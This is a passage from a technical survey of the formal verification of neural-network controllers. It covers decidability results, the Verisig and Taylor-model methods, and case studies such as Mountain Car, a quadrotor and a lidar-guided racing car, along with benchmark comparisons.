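In the journal version, Ivanov and colleagues instead suggest enlarging the input intervals slightly. The interval [2, 3] could become [10 ln 1.22, 10 ln 1.35], or about [1.989, 3.001]. A proof for the larger interval also covers the smaller one, but a violation found for the larger interval might occur only in the added part. Enlarging the intervals does not address the biases.

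Both changes are unnecessary if all parameters and endpoints are rational, by a short argument that the papers do not use. In that case, every troublesome constant is an integer power of a single number t. In the example, t is e^0.1, and the constants are t^(−1), t^(−2) and t^(−3). Tarski's procedure can treat t as an unknown and reduce the whole formula to a few conditions, each of which compares a polynomial in t with zero. Hermite proved in 1873 that e is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, and it follows that t is transcendental too. Each polynomial is therefore zero at t only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, computing t to enough digits determines the polynomial's sign. Verification with one hidden layer is therefore decidable for rational parameters and endpoints, without assuming Schanuel's conjecture.

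Ivanov and colleagues regard the restriction to one hidden layer as mild, because such networks can approximate any continuous function. However, the controllers in their 2019 case studies have two hidden layers, and a one-layer approximation of one of them would again be a different network.

### Answers up to δ

If exact equality is the obstacle, one can ask for slightly less than an exact answer. Gao, Avigad and Clarke choose a small positive rational number δ and relax every equation and inequality in a formula by that amount. Applied to a search for unsafe behaviour, their algorithm returns one of two answers:

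- "safe", which means that the original system cannot violate the property;
- "δ-unsafe", which means that the relaxed system can violate it.

A "safe" answer is an exact proof that the original system is safe, but a "δ-unsafe" answer is weaker because the original system may still be safe.

In the example, outputs above 6.5 are unsafe. With δ = 0.1, the relaxed condition is u > 6.4, which some of the network's outputs satisfy. Both answers are then correct, and the algorithm may return either. With δ = 0.0001, only "safe" is correct. δ must be smaller than the margin of 0.006 because the algorithm also relaxes the neurons' equations, and the output weights 3 and 5 magnify those errors. If the largest output were exactly 6.5, no δ would be small enough to guarantee the answer "safe".

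A δ-decision algorithm always finishes because it may return either answer in borderline cases. Ivanov and colleagues omit this when they describe δ-decidability as the result of relaxing all constraints by δ. Relaxing the constraints is not enough by itself, because the relaxed formula can be as hard to decide exactly as the original.

The result holds for all functions that a computer can approximate to any desired accuracy, including the sigmoid, ReLU, sine and the solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations. The variables must range over bounded intervals. Gao and colleagues show that the general problem becomes undecidable again if either the bounds or the relaxation is removed.

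*δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) extends this to hybrid automata with a bounded state space, a limited number of jumps and a limited time in each mode. Ivanov and colleagues use this theorem to conclude that a sigmoid network is δ-decidable after its conversion into an automaton. The conversion is not needed for a single pass, since the sigmoid is already a computable function, but it is more useful for the closed loop. The braking car's ten-second analysis has 100 jumps and at most one unit of time in each mode, so it too is δ-decidable.

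Despite this guarantee, the worst-case running time grows exponentially, and dReach, the tool that implements the method, could not handle more than a few dozen variables in the examples that Ivanov and colleagues tried. Gao and colleagues themselves give a three-variable polynomial system that Flow* encloses tightly but on which dReach does not finish in reasonable time. Verisig therefore uses Flow*, which offers no such guarantee.

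### ReLU networks in isolation

A single pass through a ReLU network is decidable without δ and without any conjecture, as Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version. If the constraints on inputs and outputs are linear, one can write the whole question as a mixed-integer linear program with one binary variable d for each neuron. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between −M and M. Its output g then satisfies

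g ≥ 0, g ≥ z, g ≤ Md, g ≤ z + M(1 − d),

where d is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. A solver looks for values that satisfy these constraints for all neurons and also violate the property. There are finitely many combinations of the binary variables, and each leaves an ordinary linear program, so the search always ends.

Deciding the question can still take a long time. Finding a violation is NP-complete, so a proposed violation is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Proving that there is no violation is coNP-complete for specifications of this kind, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*.

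ReLU networks do not fit Verisig's conversion, but in isolation they are easier to decide than sigmoid networks. The corner in the ReLU function rules out a single smooth mode, but it also leaves finitely many linear pieces, which an algorithm can check one after another. This advantage disappears if one accepts a small error. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that bounding a network's output to within a given tolerance is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks.

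### The closed loop

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that, over unlimited time, the verification question is undecidable even for ReLU networks. No algorithm can determine for every ReLU controller whether the closed loop ever reaches a given set of states, even if the plant only adopts the controller's output as its next state.

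The proof uses the controller to simulate a two-counter machine, which is a program with two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it unless it is already 0, or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. The last line stops the program. These programs are simple, but no algorithm can tell for all of them whether they ever stop.

The state of the closed loop consists of the current line number p and the two counters. One pass through the network carries out one line of the program. Subtraction is already a ReLU operation, max(0, c − 1). To find out whether p is a particular line k, the network can compute

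max(0, p − k + 1) − 2 · max(0, p − k) + max(0, p − k − 1),

which is 1 if p = k and 0 for every other whole number. The network uses such signals to apply the current instruction and leave everything else unchanged. If the unsafe states are those with p on the last line, the loop is safe exactly if the program never stops. An algorithm that decided the safety of every such loop would therefore also solve the halting problem for these machines.

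The networks in this proof are small, with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. The loop starts from a single state. Smooth activation functions do not avoid the problem, since Isac and colleagues point to similar results for recurrent sigmoid networks, which also run in a loop.

A hybrid automaton can run the same programs without any network, using one mode for each line, a variable for each counter, resets that add or subtract 1, and guards that test for 0. Reachability is therefore undecidable for hybrid automata in general, even without nonlinear differential equations. It remains undecidable when the variables are bounded, because an automaton can store the number n as 2^(−n), halving the variable to add 1 and doubling it to subtract 1. No real plant has the precision this requires for large n, but a tool analyses exact equations.

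Limiting the number of control periods avoids the halting problem. If the plant is linear and in discrete time, the controller is a ReLU network and the constraints are linear, a single mixed-integer program can encode all the periods, so the question is decidable. A sigmoid controller with a polynomial plant in discrete time gives a formula of real arithmetic with exponentials, which is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Neither result applies to most plants in continuous time, because they follow nonlinear differential equations whose solutions cannot be expressed by such formulas.

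Schilling and Zimmermann show that, when there is no time limit, an algorithm that searches one control period after another will eventually find any violation that exists. Their result covers ReLU controllers and a class of plants that includes linear dynamics with several modes, such as those of some adaptive cruise controls. If the loop is safe, however, the search may run forever, so it cannot replace a safety proof.

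Flow* instead stops at the time horizon and overapproximates the reachable set, so its safety proofs are valid, but it sometimes has to return Unknown. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens for real controllers.

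## What the original method verified

Ivanov and colleagues tried the conversion on three systems: the Mountain Car problem and a simulated quadrotor in 2019, and a racing car in 2020, which they also drove along a real hallway. They ran all three on Flow* because the systems were too large for dReach, which can handle only a few dozen variables. Even the Mountain Car controller, with 16 neurons per layer, needs 34 variables, not counting those for the car itself. The quadrotor's network needs 49 and the racing car's up to 258. General logic solvers such as z3 did not scale well either. Tools for linear hybrid automata can handle a few thousand variables, but the neurons' equations are not linear.

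### Mountain Car

The car starts at rest in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its position p and velocity v change in discrete steps. After each step the new position is p + v, and the velocity has changed by

0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p).

Here u is the network's command, a number between −1 and 1. The engine adds at most 0.0015 to the velocity per step, while the slope can take away up to 0.0025. The car therefore has to back up the left-hand hill first to gather momentum. The starting position lies between −0.6 and −0.4.

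The car earns 100 points at the goal and loses 0.1u² at every step. By the usual standard, a controller solves the problem if it averages at least 90 points over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove the stronger claim that the car earns at least 90 points from every starting position. Their controller, trained by reinforcement learning, has two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output.

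They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals. Flow* proved the property for 12 of them, taking between 465 and 1,424 seconds for each and just under three hours in total. For ten of the 12, it also proved that the car reaches the goal within 100 steps. That bound is enough to prove the reward requirement, because full thrust loses 0.1 points per step, so 100 steps lose at most 10. For the other two, the bounds were 109 and 112 steps, so the proof also had to bound how much thrust the car uses.

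The proof failed on the interval from −0.6 to −0.59. A run from −0.6 ended with a reward of 88, below the required 90, so the failure was a real violation and not just inaccuracy in the verification. Other starting positions in the interval may still earn 90 points. A controller with this defect could pass the usual test, because a single bad starting position hardly affects an average over 100 random trials. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that few training runs began in this interval, and suggest retraining the network with more of them.

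### Why the initial set had to be split

The enclosure would have been too large if it had been computed for all starting positions at once, because the network pushes the car hard to the left from the leftmost positions but only gently from positions further right. No single polynomial of limited degree describes all these commands well, so the remainder is large, and it carries over from step to step for about 100 steps. For starting positions between −0.5 and −0.48, the enclosure stays narrow until the car has climbed the left-hand hill, then widens as the car speeds back down.

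A polynomial fits better on a shorter interval. If it has degree 2, the first term it omits is cubic, so halving the interval reduces the error from that term to about an eighth, but requires a second computation. Splitting the set of starting positions does not weaken the proof, because proofs for all the pieces together cover the whole set.

Ivanov and colleagues chose the intervals by hand, with widths from 0.005 to 0.03. The narrowest are near the right end of the range, where the car can roll back far enough to hit the left boundary of the track. The car's automaton then changes mode, and Flow* has to verify each branch separately, so these intervals took longer to verify than most.

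When several variables are uncertain, the number of pieces multiplies. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes the first friendly competition between tools for closed loops with neural networks. One benchmark was an adaptive cruise control that has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. Verisig proved this for a twentieth of the leading car's position range, half of the following car's position range and a quarter of each car's velocity range. Covering the whole initial set with pieces of that size would take 640 computations (20 · 2 · 4 · 4).

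Some variables can be split more finely than others. For a similar cruise control, Ivanov and colleagues later found that uncertainty in the following car's velocity enlarged the computed sets much more than uncertainty in the leading car's position did, although the true sets differed little. This suggests splitting the velocity more finely than the position. They left automating the choice of pieces to future work.

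### A quadrotor with eight possible actions

The quadrotor follows a planned path of straight segments between obstacles. Its network receives the deviation from the plan, as three relative positions and three relative velocities, and determines the pitch θ, the roll φ and the thrust τ. The quadrotor's velocities obey

v_x′ = g tan θ, v_y′ = −g tan φ, v_z′ = τ − g, with g = 9.81 m/s².

Ivanov and colleagues trained the network to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. For this kind of plant, the optimal controller is "bang-bang", meaning it always sets each command to one of its two limits. Here the limits are −0.1 and 0.1 radians for pitch and roll, and 7.81 and 11.81 m/s² for thrust. The network has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons.

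The training method comes from *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018), which also reports a flight test of such a controller on a small Crazyflie quadrotor. The aircraft stayed well within the computed error bound, but the bound was not a rigorous guarantee because the training used a suboptimal model of the disturbance.

Ivanov and colleagues proved that, with their own network, the quadrotor never deviates from the plan by more than 0.32 metres along any axis, so it avoids the obstacles on its way to the goal. The proof covers all starting points up to 5 centimetres from the plan in each horizontal direction, with the other relative states at zero. They split this square of starting points into 16 smaller squares, each of which took between 647 and 3,534 seconds to verify, for a total of about seven and a half hours.

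The quadrotor was harder to verify than Mountain Car, which Ivanov and colleagues attribute to its discrete actions rather than its larger number of state variables. The network is smooth, but choosing the action with the largest output means that the action can change abruptly. If the outputs for pitching forwards and backwards are equal at some deviation, two quadrotors a millimetre apart, on either side of that point, accelerate in opposite directions at 0.98 m/s² each. The enclosure splits in two there, and each part may split again at the next reading.

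A well-trained controller can make the enclosure split more often, because it drives the deviation towards zero, which is roughly where the best action changes from one limit to the other. Even two possible actions at each of the 30 steps would give more than a billion paths. Every computation finished within an hour, so the actual number must have been far smaller.

The method verified only a small part of the competition's cart-pole benchmark, in which a controller balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right with a fixed force. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that Verisig proved safety for only 0.5 seconds of a 4-second scenario, with a tanh network of 48 and 24 neurons. The proof covered a hundredth of the initial set, split into 100 pieces that took an average of 947 seconds each. At that rate, verifying the same half second for the full initial set would take about 110 days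 of computation. The other two tools in the competition, NNV and Sherlock, had no results on this benchmark.

### A racing car that steers by lidar

The F1/10 is a small autonomous racing car. In the study by Ivanov and colleagues, it drives along a hallway at constant throttle and takes a right-angled turn into the next one. The network controls only the steering angle δ, which is at most 15 degrees to either side. With the measured constants inserted, the equations of motion are

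x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, v′ = 1.633 · (2.4 − v), θ′ = v tan δ / 0.45,

where θ is now the car's heading. The car approaches a top speed of 2.4 m/s, at which it can turn by about 82 degrees per second.

The network's only inputs are the distances that the car's laser scanner, or lidar, measures along its rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays with a range of 5 metres. If a wall is at distance d, a ray that meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular has length d/cos φ. Near the turn, the model has four such formulas, one for each wall the ray might hit.

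These formulas can magnify small errors. With the wall 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the length of a perpendicular ray by less than a millimetre, but a ray at 77 degrees from the perpendicular grows from 4.45 to 4.81 metres. Ivanov and colleagues could not encode this model, with its branches for the different walls, in any other tool available at the time.

Twelve controllers were trained on 21 rays each, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable variant TD3. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons. The training penalised large steering angles on straight stretches, partly because smoother controllers are easier to verify.

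Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to reach roughly the middle of the next hallway, from any starting point in a 20-centimetre range across the hallway. They split this range into 0.5-centimetre pieces, then tried 0.2 and 0.1 centimetres if the proof failed. They verified ten of the twelve controllers. The slowest took 100 pieces at an average of 4.7 hours each, or about 19 days of computation, although an 80-core machine could process many pieces at once. A later version of Verisig that skips the neurons' integration is much faster.

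The method soon reached its limit with more rays. For a controller with 41 rays and 64 neurons per layer, 98 of the 100 pieces finished. Ivanov and colleagues stopped the other two after 24 hours, so strictly speaking, 4 millimetres of the starting range remain unproved. They could not verify a larger network with 41 rays or either of two networks with 61 rays. In the successful cases, most of the computing time went into the plant, including the lidar model, and only 5 to 20 per cent went into the network, so the network was not the main obstacle.

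### Runs in the real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. Real surfaces can reflect a laser ray away from the scanner, which then detects no obstacle in that direction. The researchers therefore tested each controller ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

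| Training | Neurons per layer | Controller | Width of verified pieces | Average time per piece | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 4,126 s | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 5,652 s | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 3 | not verified | – | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 16,758 s | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 | 0.2 cm | 16,308 s | 7/10 | 4/10 |
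| DDPG | 128 | 3 | not verified | – | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 4,731 s | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 8,094 s | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 8,641 s | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 22,994 s | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 21,173 s | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 13,573 s | 9/10 | 9/10 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. The ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20, so verification made no visible difference. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in this setting, but the runs suggest only that the model describes the covered hallway fairly well. The remaining crashes still came from lidar faults, which the covers could not eliminate completely.

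In the unmodified hallway, only 72 of the 120 runs were safe. One verified controller crashed in all ten of its runs, while one that Verisig had failed to verify was safe in eight. The proofs are still correct, but they assume that every ray returns the distance to the wall, which is not true of reflected rays.

Controllers that needed a finer split of the starting range may be less robust. Those that needed only 0.5-centimetre pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs in the unmodified hallway, while those that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces were safe in 12 of 30. But the training algorithm may explain the difference, because six of the seven controllers in the first group were trained with TD3, and the seventh, trained with DDPG, was safe in only two runs.

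Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. Four of the verified controllers were then safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of simulated runs. On the real car, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 runs. Even with this fault model, they could not train a controller that handled missing rays.

### What a successful run proves

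For the racing car, a successful run of Flow* proves that the modelled car stays at least 0.3 metres from the modelled walls for 7 seconds, from any position in the starting range.

Whether the real car does the same depends on how accurate the plant and sensor models are. Ivanov and colleagues found that, with the car standing still, more than 90 per cent of the non-reflected rays were within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction, but the proof assumes no error. Adding an interval of 5 centimetres in each direction to every measurement would let the proof cover errors of that size. However, it would enlarge the enclosures and would not help with reflected rays, whose readings can be wrong by several metres.

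The motion model also leaves out the slip angle, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. Ivanov and colleagues report that this does not significantly reduce its predictive power, but in their formula the slip angle depends only on the steering, not on the speed, and reaches 7.6 degrees when the wheels are turned as far as they go.

A proof also relies on the software that produced it. Flow*'s remainder intervals must cover rounding errors as well as the terms that the polynomials omit, and a programming error could make an enclosure too small. The automaton must also be correct, but its printed definition is wrong because it omits the clock reset. Simulated runs provide a partial check, since a run that leaves the computed enclosure reveals a mistake. The automaton computes with exact real numbers, while the car's processor rounds at every operation, so a complete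 proof would also have to bound that difference.

All of these proofs hold only up to a finite time horizon. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that the same was true of every tool in the 2019 competition. In a later study of the simulated racing car, Ivanov and others avoided this limit by verifying track segments separately and linking them through conditions at the start and end of each. Their controller safely completes tracks of any length built from five kinds of segments.

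Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use logical proofs instead of flowpipes to establish collision-freedom over unlimited time. Their case study is a neural network that drives a car on a highway, with other cars ahead or behind in a single lane. The proof allows the reaction time and braking force to vary. It also revealed inconsistencies between the case study's written specification and the accompanying simulator. Prebet and colleagues tried to fix these and still found numerous counterexamples, which they take as signs of problems in the simulated training environment.

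## Replacing the integration with Taylor polynomials

The original Verisig computes each sigmoid by following a differential equation through one unit of proxy time, although only the value at the end matters. Flow* has to divide that unit into steps, and every step can enlarge the remainder. Most of this work is unnecessary because the sigmoid and all its derivatives have explicit formulas. Ivanov and colleagues therefore approximate each neuron directly with a Taylor polynomial in their 2021 journal article and calculate a bound on its error.

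A Taylor polynomial can also approximate the neuron more accurately. The cubic that Flow* gets by integrating in a single step is accurate near z = 0 but far too low at z = 3, so a neuron whose pre-activations lie around 3 needs a polynomial centred there.

### From one layer to the next

When the controller takes a reading, Flow* already has Taylor models for the measurements, because it has just computed the plant's motion. Taylor-model Verisig then repeats four steps for each layer:

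1. It applies the layer's weights and biases to the incoming Taylor models, which gives a Taylor model for every pre-activation.
2. It computes an interval that contains each pre-activation.
3. It expands the activation function around the midpoint of that interval and bounds the remainder.
4. It inserts the pre-activation's Taylor model into this polynomial, which gives a Taylor model for the neuron's output.

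The method uses the intervals only to choose the midpoint and bound the error. The output is still a polynomial in the same variables as the plant's state, so the method preserves the relationship between the two.

The third step uses Taylor's theorem. For a midpoint c and degree k,

σ(z) = σ(c) + σ′(c)(z − c) + … + σ^(k)(c)(z − c)^k/k! + R,

where R = σ^(k+1)(ξ)(z − c)^(k+1)/(k+1)! for some ξ between c and z. If the interval extends a distance r on either side of c, and the derivative of order k + 1 never exceeds D in magnitude there, then R is at most D·r^(k+1)/(k+1)! in magnitude.

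The derivatives are cheap to compute. With q = e^(−z), the first three are

q/(1 + q)², q(q − 1)/(1 + q)³, q(q² − 4q + 1)/(1 + q)⁴.

Apart from their signs, the coefficients 1; 1, 1; and 1, 4, 1 are the first rows of the triangle of Eulerian numbers, which the tool can look up in a table. To bound a derivative on an interval, the tool compares the derivative's values at the endpoints with any local maxima and minima in between. Exact formulas for these extrema exist up to the fourth derivative, and the tool uses numerical bounds for higher derivatives.

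### One neuron in numbers

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the method with the neuron σ(0.2y + 0.1). The plant has two variables, x_1 in [0, 0.1] and x_2 in [−0.1, 0.5], and the measurement y has the Taylor model

2x_1² + 3x_2² − 0.4x_1x_2 + x_1 + [−0.01, 0.01].

Interval arithmetic puts y between −0.03 and 0.884, and hence the pre-activation z between 0.094 and 0.2768. The midpoint is c = 0.1854 and the interval extends r = 0.0914 on either side. The expansion of degree 2 is

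0.5462 + 0.2479(z − c) − 0.0115(z − c)².

On this interval, the sigmoid's third derivative lies between −0.1239 and −0.1157. The remainder is therefore at most 0.1239 · 0.0914³/6, or about 0.000016, in either direction.

The article prints a different bound, which works out to −0.0000154 to −0.0000147. This range excludes zero, but the remainder is zero at z = c, where the polynomial and the sigmoid agree. The bound is correct only at the right-hand end of the interval, and a tool that used it for the whole interval would produce an enclosure that misses some of the neuron's outputs.

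For the last step, the pre-activation's Taylor model is

z = 0.1 + 0.2x_1 + 0.4x_1² + 0.6x_2² − 0.08x_1x_2 + [−0.002, 0.002].

Inserting it into the expansion and dropping all terms above degree 2 gives

0.5250 + 0.0500x_1 + 0.0995x_1² + 0.1499x_2² − 0.0200x_1x_2

and a new remainder. The measurement's own remainder contributes about 0.0005 in each direction, the dropped terms about 0.0003, and the approximation of the sigmoid only 0.000016. In this example, then, nearly all the uncertainty comes from what the neuron receives and from keeping the polynomial short.

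### An automaton without flow

The network is still a hybrid automaton, but its modes no longer have any continuous motion. Each jump applies a layer's weights and polynomials, and the next jump follows immediately. For ten seconds of driving in the earlier braking-car calculation, this reduces the integration from 50 units to 10 by removing the 40 inside the network.

The automaton is no longer exactly equivalent to the network, because each reset now adds an interval of possible errors. It overapproximates the network, which is still enough for a safety proof. Flow* had to overapproximate the integrated neurons anyway.

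### Running times

Ivanov and colleagues compared the two versions on Mountain Car, the quadrotor, the racing car and an adaptive cruise control. Each car in the cruise control obeys

x′ = v, v′ = γ, γ′ = −2γ + 2a − 0.0001v²,

where x is position, v velocity, γ acceleration and a the commanded acceleration. The network has three hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons. It receives the target speed of 30 m/s, a desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the following car's speed, the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds. The car in front brakes suddenly with a = −2. For the next five seconds, the distance must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed.

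The leading car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.05 m/s, and the following car between 10 and 11 metres at 30 to 30.05 m/s. Ivanov and colleagues split the leading car's range into 20 pieces. Taylor-model Verisig took about 25 minutes per piece, while the original Verisig took over 9 hours. The whole range therefore takes about eight hours of computation instead of more than a week.

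Most Mountain Car pieces took about half a minute instead of more than ten minutes. The racing car's pieces each took less than an hour, while some had taken more than a day with the original Verisig. The speedup was smaller for the quadrotor because Flow* spends a larger share of its time on the plant, which both versions handle the same way. Ivanov and colleagues report about a tenfold speedup overall, with no loss of precision.

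### Comparison with mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programs can represent a ReLU network exactly, with one binary variable per neuron, but they can only approximate a sigmoid network. Ivanov and colleagues enclosed each sigmoid between piecewise-linear functions with roughly 100 pieces, which gives an error of about 0.0001 per neuron. Each piece needs its own binary variable, so a network with ten layers of 128 neurons needs more than 100,000. The comparison covered only the networks because these programs cannot include the plant.

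The first test used Mountain Car networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons per layer. On the small networks, mixed-integer programming was about as fast as Taylor-model Verisig. As the networks grew, the running time of mixed-integer programming rose exponentially, until it was slower than even the original Verisig. Both versions of Verisig took time proportional to the number of layers, since each layer repeats the same computation.

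Width was harder for every method. With two layers of 100 to 1,000 neurons, all running times grew faster than the width. Mixed-integer programming sometimes solved even the largest networks, but Taylor-model Verisig was generally faster, with more predictable running times. Memory also becomes a problem, because a network with 1,000 neurons per layer has more than a million weights.

Larger input sets hardly affected Verisig's running time, but they slowed mixed-integer programming considerably on networks with 128 neurons per layer. On the cruise control, most of the mixed-integer programming runs took more than an hour, and Ivanov and colleagues stopped some after 24 hours. The runs that finished had about ten times the error of Taylor-model Verisig, partly because the network's inputs depend on each other. For example, the speed difference depends on the following car's speed, and this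 dependence is lost when each has its own interval.

The errors are measured slightly differently. Ivanov and colleagues measured Verisig's error by the width of the remainder, and the error of mixed-integer programming by the distance from output bounds that they estimated by sampling. A Taylor model's polynomial can also be hard to bound tightly, and the remainder's width does not account for this. These problems do not affect the running times.

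### Comparison with NNV

The competing tool NNV encloses the network's outputs in sets called stars and passes them to a separate tool for the plant. The stars are exact for ReLU but not for tanh. Ivanov and colleagues compared NNV with Taylor-model Verisig on the cruise control because NNV did not support plants with several modes. When the leading car started between 90 and 91 metres, NNV's enclosure at the end of the five seconds was more than three times as large as Verisig's. When the range was 90 to 92 metres, it was twice as large, but both tools were much less accurate.

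Verisig took 50 to 100 per cent longer per piece than NNV, but none of the other settings that Ivanov and colleagues tried made NNV significantly more accurate. They attribute the difference in accuracy to NNV having to convert one kind of set into another between the network and the plant, while Taylor-model Verisig keeps the same polynomials throughout.

### Why the remainder still grows

Taylor-model Verisig calculates a tight error bound for each sigmoid, but its remainders can still grow quickly as they pass through the layers. Suppose a pre-activation has the Taylor model (p, I), and the tool expands the sigmoid to degree 2 around a. The output's remainder is then

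σ″(a)/2 · (2 · B(p) · I + I²) + (σ′(a) − aσ″(a)) · I + I_σ,

where I_σ is the error of the sigmoid's expansion and B(p) is an interval that contains the values of p. (The formula in the *Verisig 2.0* paper omits the factor 1/2.) The term B(p) · I discards the shape of the set that p describes and keeps only its range. If the set of pre-activations is long and slanted, the box around it is mostly empty, which is the wrapping effect again.

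In Verisig 2.0, Ivanov and colleagues adapt two existing remedies from the analysis of differential equations.

### Preconditioning

The first remedy, preconditioning, rotates the coordinates so that the set fits better into a box. It starts by scaling all variables to the range from −1 to 1, which makes the linear terms the most important ones in most cases. For the list of a layer's pre-activations, it then proceeds as follows:

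1. Split the Taylor models into constants c, linear terms M, higher-order terms N and remainders I.
2. Factor the matrix M into QR, where Q is a rotation (or a reflection) and R is upper triangular, with only zeros below its diagonal.
3. Write the Taylor models as an inner part R + QᵀN with remainder QᵀI, followed by an outer part Q + c with no remainder.
4. Expand the sigmoids on the outer part.
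5. Insert the inner part into the result, and continue with the next layer.

Qᵀ, the transpose of Q, undoes the rotation. Rotating the inner part back therefore restores M, N and I, up to rounding errors and some widening of the intervals.

Take two neurons whose pre-activations, measured from their centres, are 0.3x_1 + 0.1x_2 and 0.4x_1 + 0.2x_2. For x_1 and x_2 between −1 and 1, they fill a thin parallelogram with area 0.08. The upright box around it is 0.8 wide and 1.2 high, so its area is 0.96, twelve times as large. The factorisation is

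| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Q | 0.6, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| R | 0.5, 0.22 | 0, 0.04 |

In the rotated coordinates, the set extends 0.72 on either side of zero in one direction and 0.04 in the other. The box around it has an area of 0.1152, only 1.44 times that of the parallelogram.

Verisig 2.0 repeats the factorisation at every layer. It could keep the parts separate in a chain, with one part for each layer, but Ivanov and colleagues expect this to help little after the first layer because the innermost part would contain most of the variation.

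### Shrink wrapping

The remainder can become large over many control periods despite the rotation. The second remedy, shrink wrapping, replaces the Taylor models with slightly larger ones that have no remainder.

Suppose the braking car's position and velocity are

s = 20 + 0.5x_1 + 0.1x_2 + [−0.02, 0.02],

v = 10 + 0.2x_1 − 0.1x_2 + [−0.01, 0.01].

The position then lies between 19.38 and 20.62 metres and the velocity between 9.69 and 10.31 m/s. Verisig 2.0 replaces the two models with s = 20 + 0.62x_1 and v = 10 + 0.31x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are new variables between −1 and 1. Flow* can treat the whole set as a polynomial again, so later errors grow more slowly.

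However, the enclosure no longer reflects that the cars further along the road also tend to be faster. More elaborate versions of shrink wrapping keep some of this information, but in initial experiments Ivanov and colleagues found the simple box just as precise. Because wrapping too often would discard too much information, the tool does it only when the remainder exceeds both 0.000001 and 1 per cent of the total range. In the example, the position's remainder is about 3 per cent of its range.

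Verisig 2.0 also processes the neurons of a layer in parallel. This is possible because each of them depends only on the layer's inputs.

### The benchmark results

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig 2.0 on ten plants, with 17 controllers in total. Plants B1 to B5 are small polynomial systems with two or three variables, and Tora is an oscillator with four. The others are the cruise control, Mountain Car, the quadrotor and the racing car. The tool had to prove that the racing car does not crash and that each of the other plants reaches a given goal region from every initial state.

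The comparison included Taylor-model Verisig, NNV and ReachNN*, which fits polynomials to samples of the network's outputs. A dash in the table means the tool could not handle the plant.

| Plant | Activation | Layers × neurons | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Taylor-model Verisig | ReachNN* | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | tanh | 2 × 20 | 38 s | 48 s | crashed | Unknown | Unknown |
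| B1 | sigmoid | 2 × 20 | 40 s | 49 s | Unknown | 69 s | Unknown |
| B2 | tanh | 2 × 20 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| B2 | sigmoid | 2 × 20 | 6 s | 8 s | 12 s | 32 s | Unknown |
| B3 | tanh | 2 × 20 | 32 s | 43 s | 98 s | 128 s | Unknown |
| B3 | sigmoid | 2 × 20 | 36 s | 47 s | 98 s | 130 s | Unknown |
| B4 | tanh | 2 × 20 | 9 s | 11 s | 23 s | 20 s | crashed |
| B4 | sigmoid | 2 × 20 | 10 s | 12 s | 24 s | 20 s | crashed |
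| B5 | tanh | 3 × 100 | 48 s | 168 s | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| B5 | sigmoid | 3 × 100 | 51 s | 196 s | 1,063 s | 31 s | Unknown |
| Tora | tanh | 3 × 20 | 43 s | 70 s | 134 s | 2,524 s | Unknown |
| Tora | sigmoid | 3 × 20 | 50 s | 83 s | 136 s | 13,402 s | Unknown |
| Cruise control | tanh | 3 × 20 | 529 s | 1,512 s | Unknown | crashed | Unknown |
| Mountain Car | sigmoid | 2 × 16 | 48 s | 52 s | 33 s | – | – |
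| Mountain Car | sigmoid | 2 × 200 | 1,241 s | 4,311 s | Unknown | – | – |
| Quadrotor | tanh | 2 × 20 | 636 s | 697 s | 703 s | – | – |
| Racing car | tanh | 2 × 64 | 3,411 s | 3,654 s | 52,021 s | – | – |

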